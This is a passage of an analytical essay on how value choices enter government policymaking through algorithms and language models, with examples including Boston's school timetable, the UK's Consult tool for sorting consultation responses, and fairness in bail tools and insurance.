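The proposed timetable would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues put the savings at up to $18 million, while Goodman gives up to $15 million a year. About 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, only 39 per cent of white students did, and they had the best times of any group. The health gains were inferred from sleep research done elsewhere.

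However, start times would have changed at 84 per cent of schools, in some cases by two hours or more. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. In WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, one father said that a two o'clock finish would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December 2017, about two weeks after the school committee voted unanimously for the new policy, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable. In a statement in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he said it had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

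The designers' best defence is that no timetable could have pleased everyone. Boston Public Schools' presentation *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) showed that at one large elementary school, every possible start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that raising the average satisfaction score by one point could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. They also argued that the algorithm let leaders follow "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of special interests.

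Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, signed an article criticising the district. He changed his mind after meeting the designers, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he notes that nearly all the protesters were white, although only about 15 per cent of families in the city's public schools are white. He thinks people would have considered the new timetable better overall if they had understood its goals.

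But a photograph of protesters is weak evidence of what absent families thought. The NAACP and a civil-rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households are less able to adjust. Goodman points out that equity could mean sharing the good times equally, sharing the disruption equally, or giving each group the times it most needs. The community had not agreed on one of these definitions. The district's survey had asked how people felt about each start time, rather than how hard it would be for them to change.

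The district had held public meetings and announced its main goals, so its value choices were not secret. But families could not see what those goals meant for their own school until the timetable came out. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), Goodman suggests that people might have put more weight on stability if they had been able to experiment with the model earlier. She also allows that too many families might have found the changes unacceptable however well the district explained them.

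Boston kept the team's new bus routes, which removed about 50 buses and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. The routes also relied on the team's mathematics, but far fewer people had reason to object to them.

Two of the designers later helped San Francisco change the times of its 133 schools. According to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, they replaced Boston's slow search for a single best timetable with a spreadsheet tool that produced options in seconds. Officials could add their own constraints and compare the results. San Francisco adopted new times in 2021, saving about $5.5 million a year, and a survey a year later suggested that most elementary-school parents and staff approved.

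The tool may well have helped, but San Francisco also had two advantages over Boston. Its schools were teaching online, so families' routines had already changed. The state had also already decided part of the goal by passing a law that would soon bar high schools from starting before 8:30.

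## Which value choices enter when governments use AI to make policy?

San Francisco's officials typed their constraints into a spreadsheet and compared the resulting timetables. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read, summarise and draft documents. An official who asks one to summarise ten thousand letters or draft a regulation may never state a goal, a constraint or a weight. Value choices still enter through the question, the documents supplied, the list of themes, the method of counting and the way the developer trained the model.

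### Reading comments and drafting rules

American agencies have to publish most proposed rules, invite public comments and give reasons for their decisions. Some now use AI to sort the comments. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts documents. The main value choice in the Treasury tool is what it is asked to find. Someone could ask the same model which dangers no regulation covers, and would get a very different list.

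The Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini draft rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." At a demonstration, a presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. By one employee's account, he also called most of what goes into a rule's preamble "word salad". But an agency explains its reasons in the preamble, so readers would look there for a defence of its value choices.

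The presenter typed in keywords on a topic, and Gemini produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking. Keywords identify a subject but not a goal, so any goal in the draft has to come from the model. Staff could correct that goal, but the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

British departments have mainly used language models to read what the public sends in. The government's Incubator for AI built Consult, which finds themes in written answers and records which answers contain them. The Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, developed its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute.

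In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to help write and amend laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, told the Associated Press that it would never have reached a vote if he had disclosed this. He said the draft also included a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter, which he had not asked for. The deadline is a small value choice about how long a household should wait, and no politician had thought of it before it appeared in the draft.

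### Official claims of neutrality

A memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), makes it a condition of federal contracts that language models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued its own purchasing guidance on the rule. The executive order behind the memorandum gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, so the government's definition of neutrality favors one side of a current political dispute.

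The rule applies to developers more than to officials. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. An official can therefore still ask a compliant model for the best case for a policy the minister has already chosen. The request is legitimate because governments need advocates as well as analysts, but the resulting memo will be one-sided even if the model is neutral.

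OMB also lists what agencies may ask vendors to disclose, including the standing instructions for how a model should respond when information is contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation", and the results of tests that compare answers to paired political questions. These disclosures could expose some of a developer's value choices, but each agency decides whether it needs them. The required minimum is a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to send feedback.

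Scottish officials made a different claim after the first live test of Consult. Think Digital Partners' *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (2025) reports that one official said it "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent" by giving analysts less opportunity to project their preconceptions. Consistency is an advantage when several tired people are sorting thousands of letters, but a tool can also apply a one-sided list of themes consistently.

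### Seventeen questions about disability benefits

In March 2025 the British government proposed changes to its support for disabled people and those with health conditions, including tighter eligibility for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) describes how the department used Consult to analyse the responses.

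The first value choice was what to ask. The consultation's 17 questions did not include whether to tighten the PIP rule. The second question was about what support the department could give people who would lose the benefit because of the change. Of the 47,983 responses, 33,220 answered questions the government had not asked, and nearly all of these responses came through two surveys by one campaigning platform. *Green paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics*, an article on the claimants' website Benefits and Work, attributes these responses to the topics the consultation left out.

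Many people who did answer the second question rejected its premise, and Consult's analysis recorded their objection clearly even though the question was narrow. The most common theme, in 5,917 answers, was a call to keep the existing rule. The department reported this as 52 per cent of responses, or "over half", but it also counted 12,526 responses to that question, which would make the share 47 per cent. It seems to have calculated its percentages for that question from about 11,460 answers, perhaps because it excluded some. By the time the department reported these figures, the government had dropped the change after a revolt by its own MPs.

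The next choice was the context. DSIT's *Consult*, the technology department's public record of the tool, sets out the steps as of May 2025:

- The program expands each question with context, typically from a summary of the consultation's aims.
- A language model marks each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
- The model lists topics in batches of answers, then merges similar topics.
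- It rewords topics that express agreement or disagreement, to produce a "neutral topic framework".
- It assigns each answer to any topics that fit, and gives a reason.

The first step gives the model a summary of the policy context, so the government's aims influence how its critics' answers are interpreted. An answer about rent arrears may seem irrelevant if the summary gives the aim as helping people into work, but it is central if the aim is to prevent hardship. Leaving the context out would cause other problems, because consultations contain many acronyms and legal terms that the model might misinterpret.

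Neutral wording can also lose information. Suppose 300 people write that a new rule would take away their independence and 100 write that it would encourage independence. A topic called "Independence" would have 400 mentions, and a reader would need the separate record of agreement to see that people disagreed. The department's published themes kept some of the information about which side people took, with names such as "Stop Benefit Cuts".

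### Who decides which themes exist

Officials then edited Consult's long list. They could add, modify, split or combine themes, partly to make them relevant to the policy questions. The answers about how to talk to people who have little contact with the department show how much this can matter:

| Theme | Answers |
|---|---|
| Accessible communication methods | 1,438 |
| Flexible and accessible delivery methods | 809 |
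| Avoid punitive measures | 741 |
| Harmful mandatory conversations | 741 |
| Voluntary initial contact | 678 |

Accessible communication was the most common theme. The last three themes are all about compulsion, and together they cover between 741 and 2,160 answers, because one answer can contain several themes. If they cover more than 1,438, an analyst who merged them would have reported compulsion as the public's main concern. Another analyst could also merge the first two themes, which might make accessibility the main concern again. Each list would accurately summarize the same answers.

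Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of Cambridge University, studied this problem directly. As they explain in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026), they analysed 63 English-language United Nations documents on AI in four ways. Five experts read them by hand, which set the standard for depth. The other three methods used software:

| Method | Labelled points, each with a quotation | Themes |
|---|---|---|
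| Statistical model that finds words occurring together | None | 14 rough topics |
| Analysts working with a custom version of GPT-4 and a written protocol | 713 | 12 |
| Script that sent each document to the model with fixed instructions | 473 | 57, reduced to 9 |

The script treated every document separately and produced 57 overlapping themes. Although this looked like the most automatic use of a language model, Turobov and Coyle wrote the criteria for merging the themes and checked the remaining ones against the quotations. They concluded that whoever writes those criteria "decides which themes exist". They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods, since each offers a different balance of speed, cost, depth and control.

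The study is small. All four methods found the same core subjects, including human rights and security, so a minister who wanted only a rough overview could have used any of them. The model dated from 2024 and had trouble with very long documents, which a current one would handle better. But the main conclusion does not depend on the model's quality, because with a more capable model someone would still have to decide whether to file "avoid punitive measures" with "voluntary contact". Washington's budget analysts faced a similar choice over whether to file school lunches under farming or child health.

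Turobov and Coyle recommend that analysts develop the themes themselves after a model does the first labelling, and that a named official approve the method. They treat the written protocol as a governance document because it records what the model was told to do.

### Common views and important ones

The department listed the ten most common themes for each question and put everything else under "Other", including answers that did not address the question. "Other" covered 13 per cent of the answers about the right age to start claiming PIP, but 64 per cent of those about how to deliver Access to Work, a scheme that funds practical help for disabled employees. The Access to Work table therefore shows little of what most respondents said.

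An official who asks an AI model to summarize the "main" concerns in public comments, without defining "main", leaves a value choice to the model. Frequency is a reasonable first guide to what matters, but not the only one. Suppose 1,000 people comment on a new bus route. Six hundred dislike the later timetable, thirty wheelchair users report that the new stop has steps, and one driver points out that the shifts would exceed the legal limit on working hours. The summary could start with any of these, depending on whether "main" means the most common, the most serious for those affected, or the most likely to stop the plan.

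Counting responses also requires deciding how much weight to give each one. The department received responses from 511 charities and representative organisations, and it counted each response once in its percentages, however many people the organisation represents. Weighting charities by membership would give more influence to people who had not written in, and perhaps to some who disagreed with their charity.

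Human editing can protect minority views. Officials sometimes kept less common themes that they considered particularly important, and the department promised to consider responses outside the top ten. This is a good safeguard against judging views only by how often they appear, but it lets officials whose department made the proposal decide which less common views matter.

### Checking the machine against people

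Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested how well the tool matched themes to answers in the benefits consultation. It involved 125 reviewers and 87,738 answers, and used a standard score called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct themes / (2 × correct themes + wrongly added themes + missed themes)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement. If a reviewer finds two themes in an answer and Consult finds only one of them, the score is 2/3. The formula penalises a missed theme as much as an invented one, which is a value choice of the kind Rudner described. Someone worried about overlooking the public's views would penalise missed themes more. Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so by their judgement Consult's errors were mostly missed themes.

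| | Identical themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But the reviewers saw Consult's themes first and changed what they thought was wrong, which nearly guarantees this result even if their changes were arbitrary. Suppose two reviewers each change Consult's themes for 27 answers out of 100, chosen at random. Each then agrees with Consult on 73 answers, but they agree with each other on only about 53, the ones that both left alone.

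A fairer test hides the AI's output from the human reviewers. In an earlier trial that DSIT describes, two policy advisers labelled answers, and a senior adviser's labels served as the standard. The two advisers matched the senior adviser on 70 to 73 per cent of themes, and Consult did so on 62 per cent. The two advisers agreed with each other only 62 per cent of the time. The trial was small and used an older model, so it is weak evidence about the best tools of late 2026. The Department for Transport used a better design, testing its tool both with reviewers who could see the AI's output and with reviewers who could not.

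The evidence on broad conclusions favours Consult. In the benefits consultation, the reviewers' changes moved a theme by half a place in the rankings on average, though the comparison left out themes found in fewer than 5 per cent of answers. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026), which covers the Scottish test on cosmetic procedures, found that Consult's rankings were almost the same as those of expert reviewers, and reported an F1 score of 0.76. This is probably good enough for a department that wants to know the five most common points.

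The Incubator for AI also reported "no evidence of bias", on the grounds that Consult performed about equally well on answers from disabled and non-disabled people (F1 scores of 0.819 and 0.815). This is useful evidence against one kind of unfairness, but it cannot show whether the questions or the officials' list of themes were fair.

### What the developer has already chosen

The version of Consult that DSIT described ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the department acknowledged that such models may have biases from their training data. Developers also deliberately train models to behave in certain ways, and some publish documents setting out the rules. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) calls these documents the highest-leverage point for aligning AI with human values.

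OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within limits OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value, and their instructions are usually the best evidence of that.

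These defaults matter most when an official leaves something open. If an official asks for "the main options" on disability benefits, the model has to choose how many to list, whether to include doing nothing, and whether to list an expensive option alongside a cheap one. Faithfulness to the official's intent is a reason for it to favour what the official seems to want. The people who will lose or gain the benefit don't give the instructions, so their wishes affect the answer only through the official, the documents or the model's other values.

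OpenAI has a good reason not to limit its models to instructions it considers good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that such a limit would have the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Most people would rather have an elected government set the aims of benefits policy than a software company. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover a government tool built on an OpenAI model, where the government writes the instructions.

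### Does the advice change, and do people follow it?

Different AI models can give different policy advice on the same problem. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios on topics such as military escalation and alliances. Some models, including Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the ranking is out of date, but the experiment still shows that a foreign ministry could change the advice it gets by changing its supplier, without anyone deciding to be more aggressive.

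The language of a prompt can also affect how a model judges people. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) had models describe political figures in English and in Chinese, and found that the same model judged them differently in the two languages. Describing politicians is quite different from advising them, but a government that works in several languages would be wise to compare a model's answers across those languages.

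A politically biased model can also sway its users. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Americans work with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. In one task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among schools, welfare, veterans and public safety. Those given a liberal or conservative model moved towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's.

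These participants were members of the public with no colleagues, budgets or minister to answer to, so officials may be harder to sway. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. But the algorithms in these experiments gave only simple predictions, whereas a language model can write a fluent argument and answer objections. The civil servants had also just lived through the childcare-benefit scandal, which probably made them more careful.

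### How officials manage without AI

Critics can make AI policymaking look worse than it is by comparing it with the work of careful, impartial officials, because human policymaking is not always careful or impartial. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026), a former director of the Incubator for AI, recalls watching four men from the same school make policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning. She argues that policies nearly always fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws.

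Her main example is a reform of the probation service in England and Wales that began in 2014, in which officials chose a bad proxy without using a computer. The Ministry of Justice gave 21 private companies contracts that paid partly by results, but reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, while the number of further offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

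The case supports Gilbert's low opinion of unaided policymaking better than it supports her diagnosis. Probation staff objected to the reform, and the ministry went ahead anyway. Ministers would have ignored the same objection from a language model. A model would have been more useful to the men with the pizza, who had no expert in the room to object and could have asked it at midnight what was wrong with their plan.

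AI can also widen the range of futures that officials consider. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) argues that governments should use AI to explore several possible outcomes, including unexpected and desirable ones, rather than to predict a single future. The paper cites a study in which language models improved human forecasters' accuracy by 23 per cent without making their forecasts more alike. The continued variety is encouraging, because government advisers who all consult the same model might otherwise lose the disagreement that exposes bad assumptions.

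The practical case for using AI in consultations is strong. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. It agreed with human analysts 83 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent agreement between two human teams. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If that was their total time, it averages about a second and a half per response, so they must have checked only samples. Even so, the manual method is slow, and its theme lists contain the same kinds of value choice.

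### Where the historical comparison breaks down

The older projects are a good guide to some of these choices. The benefits consultation's questions limited what it covered, and it used frequency as a proxy for importance. It grouped people's concerns into themes, much as Los Angeles's planners grouped neighbourhoods. In each case someone could have chosen differently without getting any facts wrong.

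The comparison is weaker for the objective function. Forrester published his equations, so Kadanoff could rescore the same city. A language model that drafts a rule has no formula for that task that would show critics how much weight safety or cost received. Its developer used mathematical objectives in training, but these score the model's general behaviour and are not specific to disability benefits or gas pipelines. Asking the model to explain its priorities may help, but the explanation may not describe what produced the draft.

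On the other hand, a language model can produce arguments, which a linear program cannot. In the example of two programmes at the start, a linear program would pick A for its larger total gain without presenting any case for B. An official can ask a language model to make the best case for each, then to name any group that both cases leave out. The model could also apply Werner Ulrich's twelve boundary questions to a draft policy in a few minutes. It might miss the migrant workers, especially if none of the documents mention them, but the analyst in that example missed them too.

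Trying several formulations has also become much easier than it was for the Resources for the Future team, which did no sensitivity tests. At the price of the water review, a department could analyse 50,000 responses under ten lists of themes for £2,400. It would have to repeat each version, because a model's answers can vary between runs, and small changes of wording may affect the results as much as a change of goal. A conclusion that appeared under all ten lists would deserve more confidence than one that appeared under a single list.

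However, officials must be willing to look, and outsiders need a way to check. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling writes that American agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules. People who want to challenge such rules in court therefore cannot identify them. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking, but considers policy decisions "human terrain". Agencies may not keep the prompts either. *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports on guidance that leaves agencies to judge which AI material they should preserve.

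Consult is easier to examine because the Incubator for AI has published its code. If the Department for Work and Pensions released the responses with names removed, a disability charity could run them through Consult again with its own list of themes and see whether compulsion was the most common.

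## Does writing a problem down as mathematics hide value choices or expose them?

A charity could run Consult again with its own list of themes. It could not do this with an official who read ten thousand letters and reported the main concerns, and even an honest official may not know why some letters seemed more important than others. This difference is the best argument for writing a problem down as mathematics, and researchers who study discrimination have developed the argument in detail.

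### Testing a program, questioning a manager

Suppose a firm rejects a woman for a sales job. If a manager made the choice, her lawyer has to prove what was in the manager's mind, and the manager may lie or sincerely not know. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that proving discrimination should be easier when the firm has used machine learning. A "trainer" algorithm searches the records of past employees for the rule that best predicts some outcome, such as sales, and a "screener" algorithm applies that rule to new applicants. Someone has to specify the outcome before the trainer can run, so the lawyer has a definite goal to ask about.

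Nobody can tell what a complicated program will do by reading its code, but a lawyer can test it by changing one fact about an applicant and seeing whether the score changes, or by training the program again to predict something else. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force, where some officers make many arrests and others are good at building rapport with residents. Suppose, to use invented figures, that women are 40 per cent of applicants, 20 per cent of those who rank highest for predicted arrests, and 35 per cent of those who rank highest for predicted rapport. The choice of outcome then accounts for 15 of the 20 missing percentage points, a figure that cross-examining a recruiting officer could not produce.

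The argument depends on rules that require the firm to keep its training data and the other parts of the algorithm, and to let outsiders experiment with them. Many places lack such rules. Without them, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They also limit the argument to screening, which means picking people from a pool. Smart Check and the health-care algorithm do this, but a language model drafting a regulation does not.

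Bail tools show how writing down a prediction target can expose a value choice. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out that some American tools predict the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. Bail law is concerned with narrower and more serious risks, that the defendant will flee or hurt someone. Many people miss hearings because they have no transport or got the date wrong, so the tools make them look more dangerous than they are. Critics could identify this mismatch because someone had to specify what the tools predict. A judge can make the same mistake without leaving a record of it.

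### The price of being precise

Abebe and colleagues, who include Jon Kleinberg, argue more generally that formalising a problem gives the public something definite to dispute. They cite research on subsidies for households that suddenly lose income, in which two reasonable goals sometimes put the households in exactly opposite orders. An invented example with three households shows how this can happen:

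| Household | Risk of eviction without a subsidy | Risk with a subsidy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| C | 20% | 0% | 20 points |

An agency that wants as few evictions as possible should help C first, then B, then A. One that wants to protect whoever is in most danger should help them in the reverse order. Both agencies could say they were preventing evictions, and a caseworker told only to prevent evictions could follow either order without noticing the choice.

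Writing a law as a formula can also move a value choice from the legislature to the programming team. Legislators often word laws broadly because no majority could agree on a more specific plan, as Abebe and colleagues acknowledge. A vague law against eviction might pass with the votes of people who would help A first and people who would help C first. When a programmer turns that law into an objective function, one side loses, perhaps without hearing about it, although anyone who reads the formula can see the choice.

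Some values are at a disadvantage as soon as officials decide to use a model, because they are hard to quantify or because nobody has collected data on them. A model that scores people may also draw attention away from the policy that affects them. Abebe and colleagues quote the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1979 that researchers should evaluate "not students or welfare recipients but alternative policies". Someone with full access to a welfare-fraud model could see how a city scores applicants, but not whether the benefit is enough to live on.

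### Why officials want a formula

Officials may adopt a formula to protect themselves rather than to make their reasoning clear. The historian Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that strict rules of calculation flourish where people distrust officials. He compares them with tax codes, which are detailed because governments don't trust citizens to pay a fair share, and citizens wouldn't trust an official to decide what each of them owed. An official who follows the rules gives up discretion and becomes harder to accuse of favouritism, which Porter calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence".

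His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorised. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom looked closely at the figures. But electricity companies and railways, which saw the Corps as a competitor, sent representatives to hearings to ask how it had estimated freight traffic and what interest rates it had assumed.

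The choice of interest rate can decide whether a project passes a cost-benefit test. A hypothetical dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $5 million a year for fifty years. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, those benefits are worth about $129 million today, so the dam passes. At 5 per cent, they are worth about $91 million, so it fails. Choosing the rate partly means deciding how much people fifty years from now should count, yet the rate looks like one technical figure among many.

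The companies won few of these disputes, but their questions made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion. The Corps then fought with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, over which of them would build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was supposed to depend on the balance of benefits between flood control and irrigation, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, the government moved towards uniform methods and recruited economists to apply them.

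Porter's history gives some support to both sides. The cost-benefit test gave the Corps's opponents something definite to attack, much as Kleinberg and colleagues would expect. But while the agencies disagreed, anyone could see that the answer depended on the method. A uniform method hides this dependence, although someone still has to choose the interest rate. The opponents were also unusually well equipped to question the figures. A railway could pay an expert to check a freight forecast, but a farmer whose land the reservoir would flood probably could not.

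In the Triple Canopy interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter grants that officials who use their own discretion may favour people close to them, which is especially bad for anyone they regard as different. He would keep rules but temper them with professional discretion.

Rerunning a model with different goals also doesn't correct errors in its data. Porter recalls in *Our touching faith in numbers* that, during the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump realised testing fewer people would reduce the measured number of cases. If an analyst ran a model on those figures, its answers would be based on the same undercount whatever goal the analyst chose.

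### Fairness by arithmetic

*The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) recounts attempts to settle questions of fairness by calculation since at least the seventeenth century. Some of the calculations helped. When England and Scotland negotiated their union in 1706, they had to decide how much England should pay Scottish stakeholders to compensate for higher future taxes. A compound-interest calculation, which could put a value on the taxes but not on Scotland's independence, produced a figure of £398,085 and ten shillings, and the English agreed to pay it.

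Ochigame's more troubling cases come from American insurance. In 1881 the life insurers Prudential and Metropolitan began charging Black customers more than white ones and justified this with average death rates. Three years later Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature, proposed a bill to ban the practice. His opponents cited the death statistics, but Chappelle and his allies argued from Black Americans' potential to achieve equality. The bill passed, and five other states later passed similar laws.

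Civil-rights and feminist campaigners objected to risk-based insurance prices again in the 1970s. The industry answered with "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for her own risk, and presented it as a technical matter beyond the campaigners' grasp. By the early 1980s it had defeated their campaign for a federal law requiring unisex insurance.

Suppose one group of customers costs an insurer $100 per person and another group of the same size costs $200. The insurer can cover its claims by charging each group its own cost or by charging everyone $150. Better statistics could make the cost estimates more accurate, but they would not show which prices were fair.

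Ochigame concludes that each attempt to prescribe a formula as inherently fair has met organised resistance from the people affected. Ochigame's history is short and mostly covers disputes, so it is weak evidence for such a general claim. The contrast between the two insurance campaigns is more informative. In both, campaigners knew that insurers priced by risk and knew the insurers' stated reason for it. The campaigners won when legislators treated the prices as a question about equality, and lost after the industry had persuaded people that actuaries should decide the question.

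### What outsiders need

Publishing a formula helps only people who can use it. Kadanoff could rescore Forrester's simulated city, but the equations would have been no use to a family in a district chosen for demolition on the basis of the model. Boston's parents could not try other weights either, but they needed no mathematics to object to a 7:15 start once the timetable came out, and they had enough political influence to stop it.

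The power to change a decision therefore matters more than skill. People who can stop a plan can insist on an explanation they understand, whereas a skilled critic without that power can only hope officials will listen. In Kadanoff's paper, nobody had a vote on the goal.

Abebe and colleagues also warn that when critics show a tool to be biased or inaccurate, its makers may respond by improving it, even if the critics thought nobody should use it at all. They cite Kevin Haggerty, who wondered whether campaigners who argued that surveillance cameras did not work would be thrilled if the cameras did work.

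### Showing people the alternatives

A department can make a value choice easier to see by showing the results of several settings side by side, as Rider's trade-off parameter did for New York's fire managers. The US Census Bureau did something similar for the public. The bureau uses a method called differential privacy, which adds random errors to published figures to keep anyone from working out a particular person's answers. Larger errors protect privacy better but make the figures less accurate. An error of five people hardly matters in a city of 500,000, but it makes a village of 40 look an eighth larger or smaller.

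The bureau published "demonstration data" from different versions of the method. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) explains that this let people explore how each version would affect their interests. A town planner could look up the town's figures without understanding the algorithm. After data users commented, the bureau chose a more accurate setting for the 2020 figures that states use to draw electoral districts. This is good evidence that showing alternatives can change a decision, but the bureau was asking which settings to use, not whether to use the method. Alabama sued unsuccessfully to make the bureau abandon it.

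Mulligan and Bamberger use "governance-by-design" to mean deliberately building values or policies into technology. They think governments and companies often do this badly, because technical details hide the political choices. They recommend regulators who know both the technology and the field in question, and public participation throughout a system's life. They also call for "political visibility", meaning that people can see that a political question is at stake. Documentation alone may not be enough for that. Designers should leave value settings adjustable where possible, since different uses may call for a different balance of values.

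The drawback of adjustable settings is that whoever runs the system can change them. Cybersyn's recovery time was one such setting, and the factories never got the head start it was meant to give them. Policies of the kind Mulligan and Bamberger describe also last only as long as a government supports them, though the two call their approach durable. Their examples come from the Biden administration, in which Mulligan served as a deputy chief technology officer, and President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

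### Inviting people earlier

Community-based system dynamics involves the public before anyone has settled on a goal. It uses Forrester's method but gives residents, patients or caseworkers much of the work that he did with experts. They meet to draw the causes and feedback loops they see in a problem, and a modeller can help them turn the drawing into a simulation. In 2020 Donald Martin, a researcher at Google, and four colleagues proposed using it to formulate problems for machine learning. Before anyone chose cost as a proxy for illness, patients who drew a diagram of the health-care system might have pointed out that people who live far from a clinic have lower medical bills. But Martin's paper did not test whether such meetings change what developers build.

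*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) proposes a more formal process for governments deciding how to respond to an AI system. Participants set the rules of discussion in a "coordinative" space and argue about what the system means in a "communicative" one. Policymakers then reach a conclusion and account for it in a "decision" space. Fourie wants them to consider what the system would enable people to do, as well as its risks. That could widen the options, as de Zwart did by suggesting a search for people who were missing out on welfare. The separate decision space also makes it clearer who is responsible. However, officials could still listen to the arguments in the communicative space and ignore them when making the decision. Like Martin's paper, the article offers a design but no evidence that it works.

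Someone also has to decide whom to invite. The Bariloche team stated its egalitarian norms openly, but a small group of scientists had chosen them on behalf of four regions of the world. A workshop on making a fraud detector fairer will probably attract people who accept that there should be a fraud detector. In the bail debate, some civil-rights groups oppose the tools in their present form, and some scholars doubt that any workable version would be acceptable, a conclusion that a process cannot reach if it has no option to reject the tool.

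Taking part does not guarantee influence either. Amsterdam's recipients' council called for an end to Smart Check, and the city carried on with it. Organisers could make participation more meaningful by saying before the first meeting what will happen if participants reject the project. They could also hold that meeting before signing a contract, when stopping would still cost little.

### Would AI make government easier to check?

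Outsiders often lack the time and skill to examine a model or a long regulation. In 2026 two American researchers disagreed about how much AI would help. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the experts are doing. American law has responded by requiring more records and more procedure, which are also hard to follow. Revising the national limit for fine particles in the air took three years and drew 700,000 comments. The agency wrote a 200-page preamble, although the law requires a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose.

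Caputo thinks AI could make understanding much cheaper. An agency could use it to process the comments, and a judge or a residents' group could use it to find which assumptions in the 200 pages the limit depends on. He proposes three legal changes:

- A dossier would record the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system that an agency uses in a decision.
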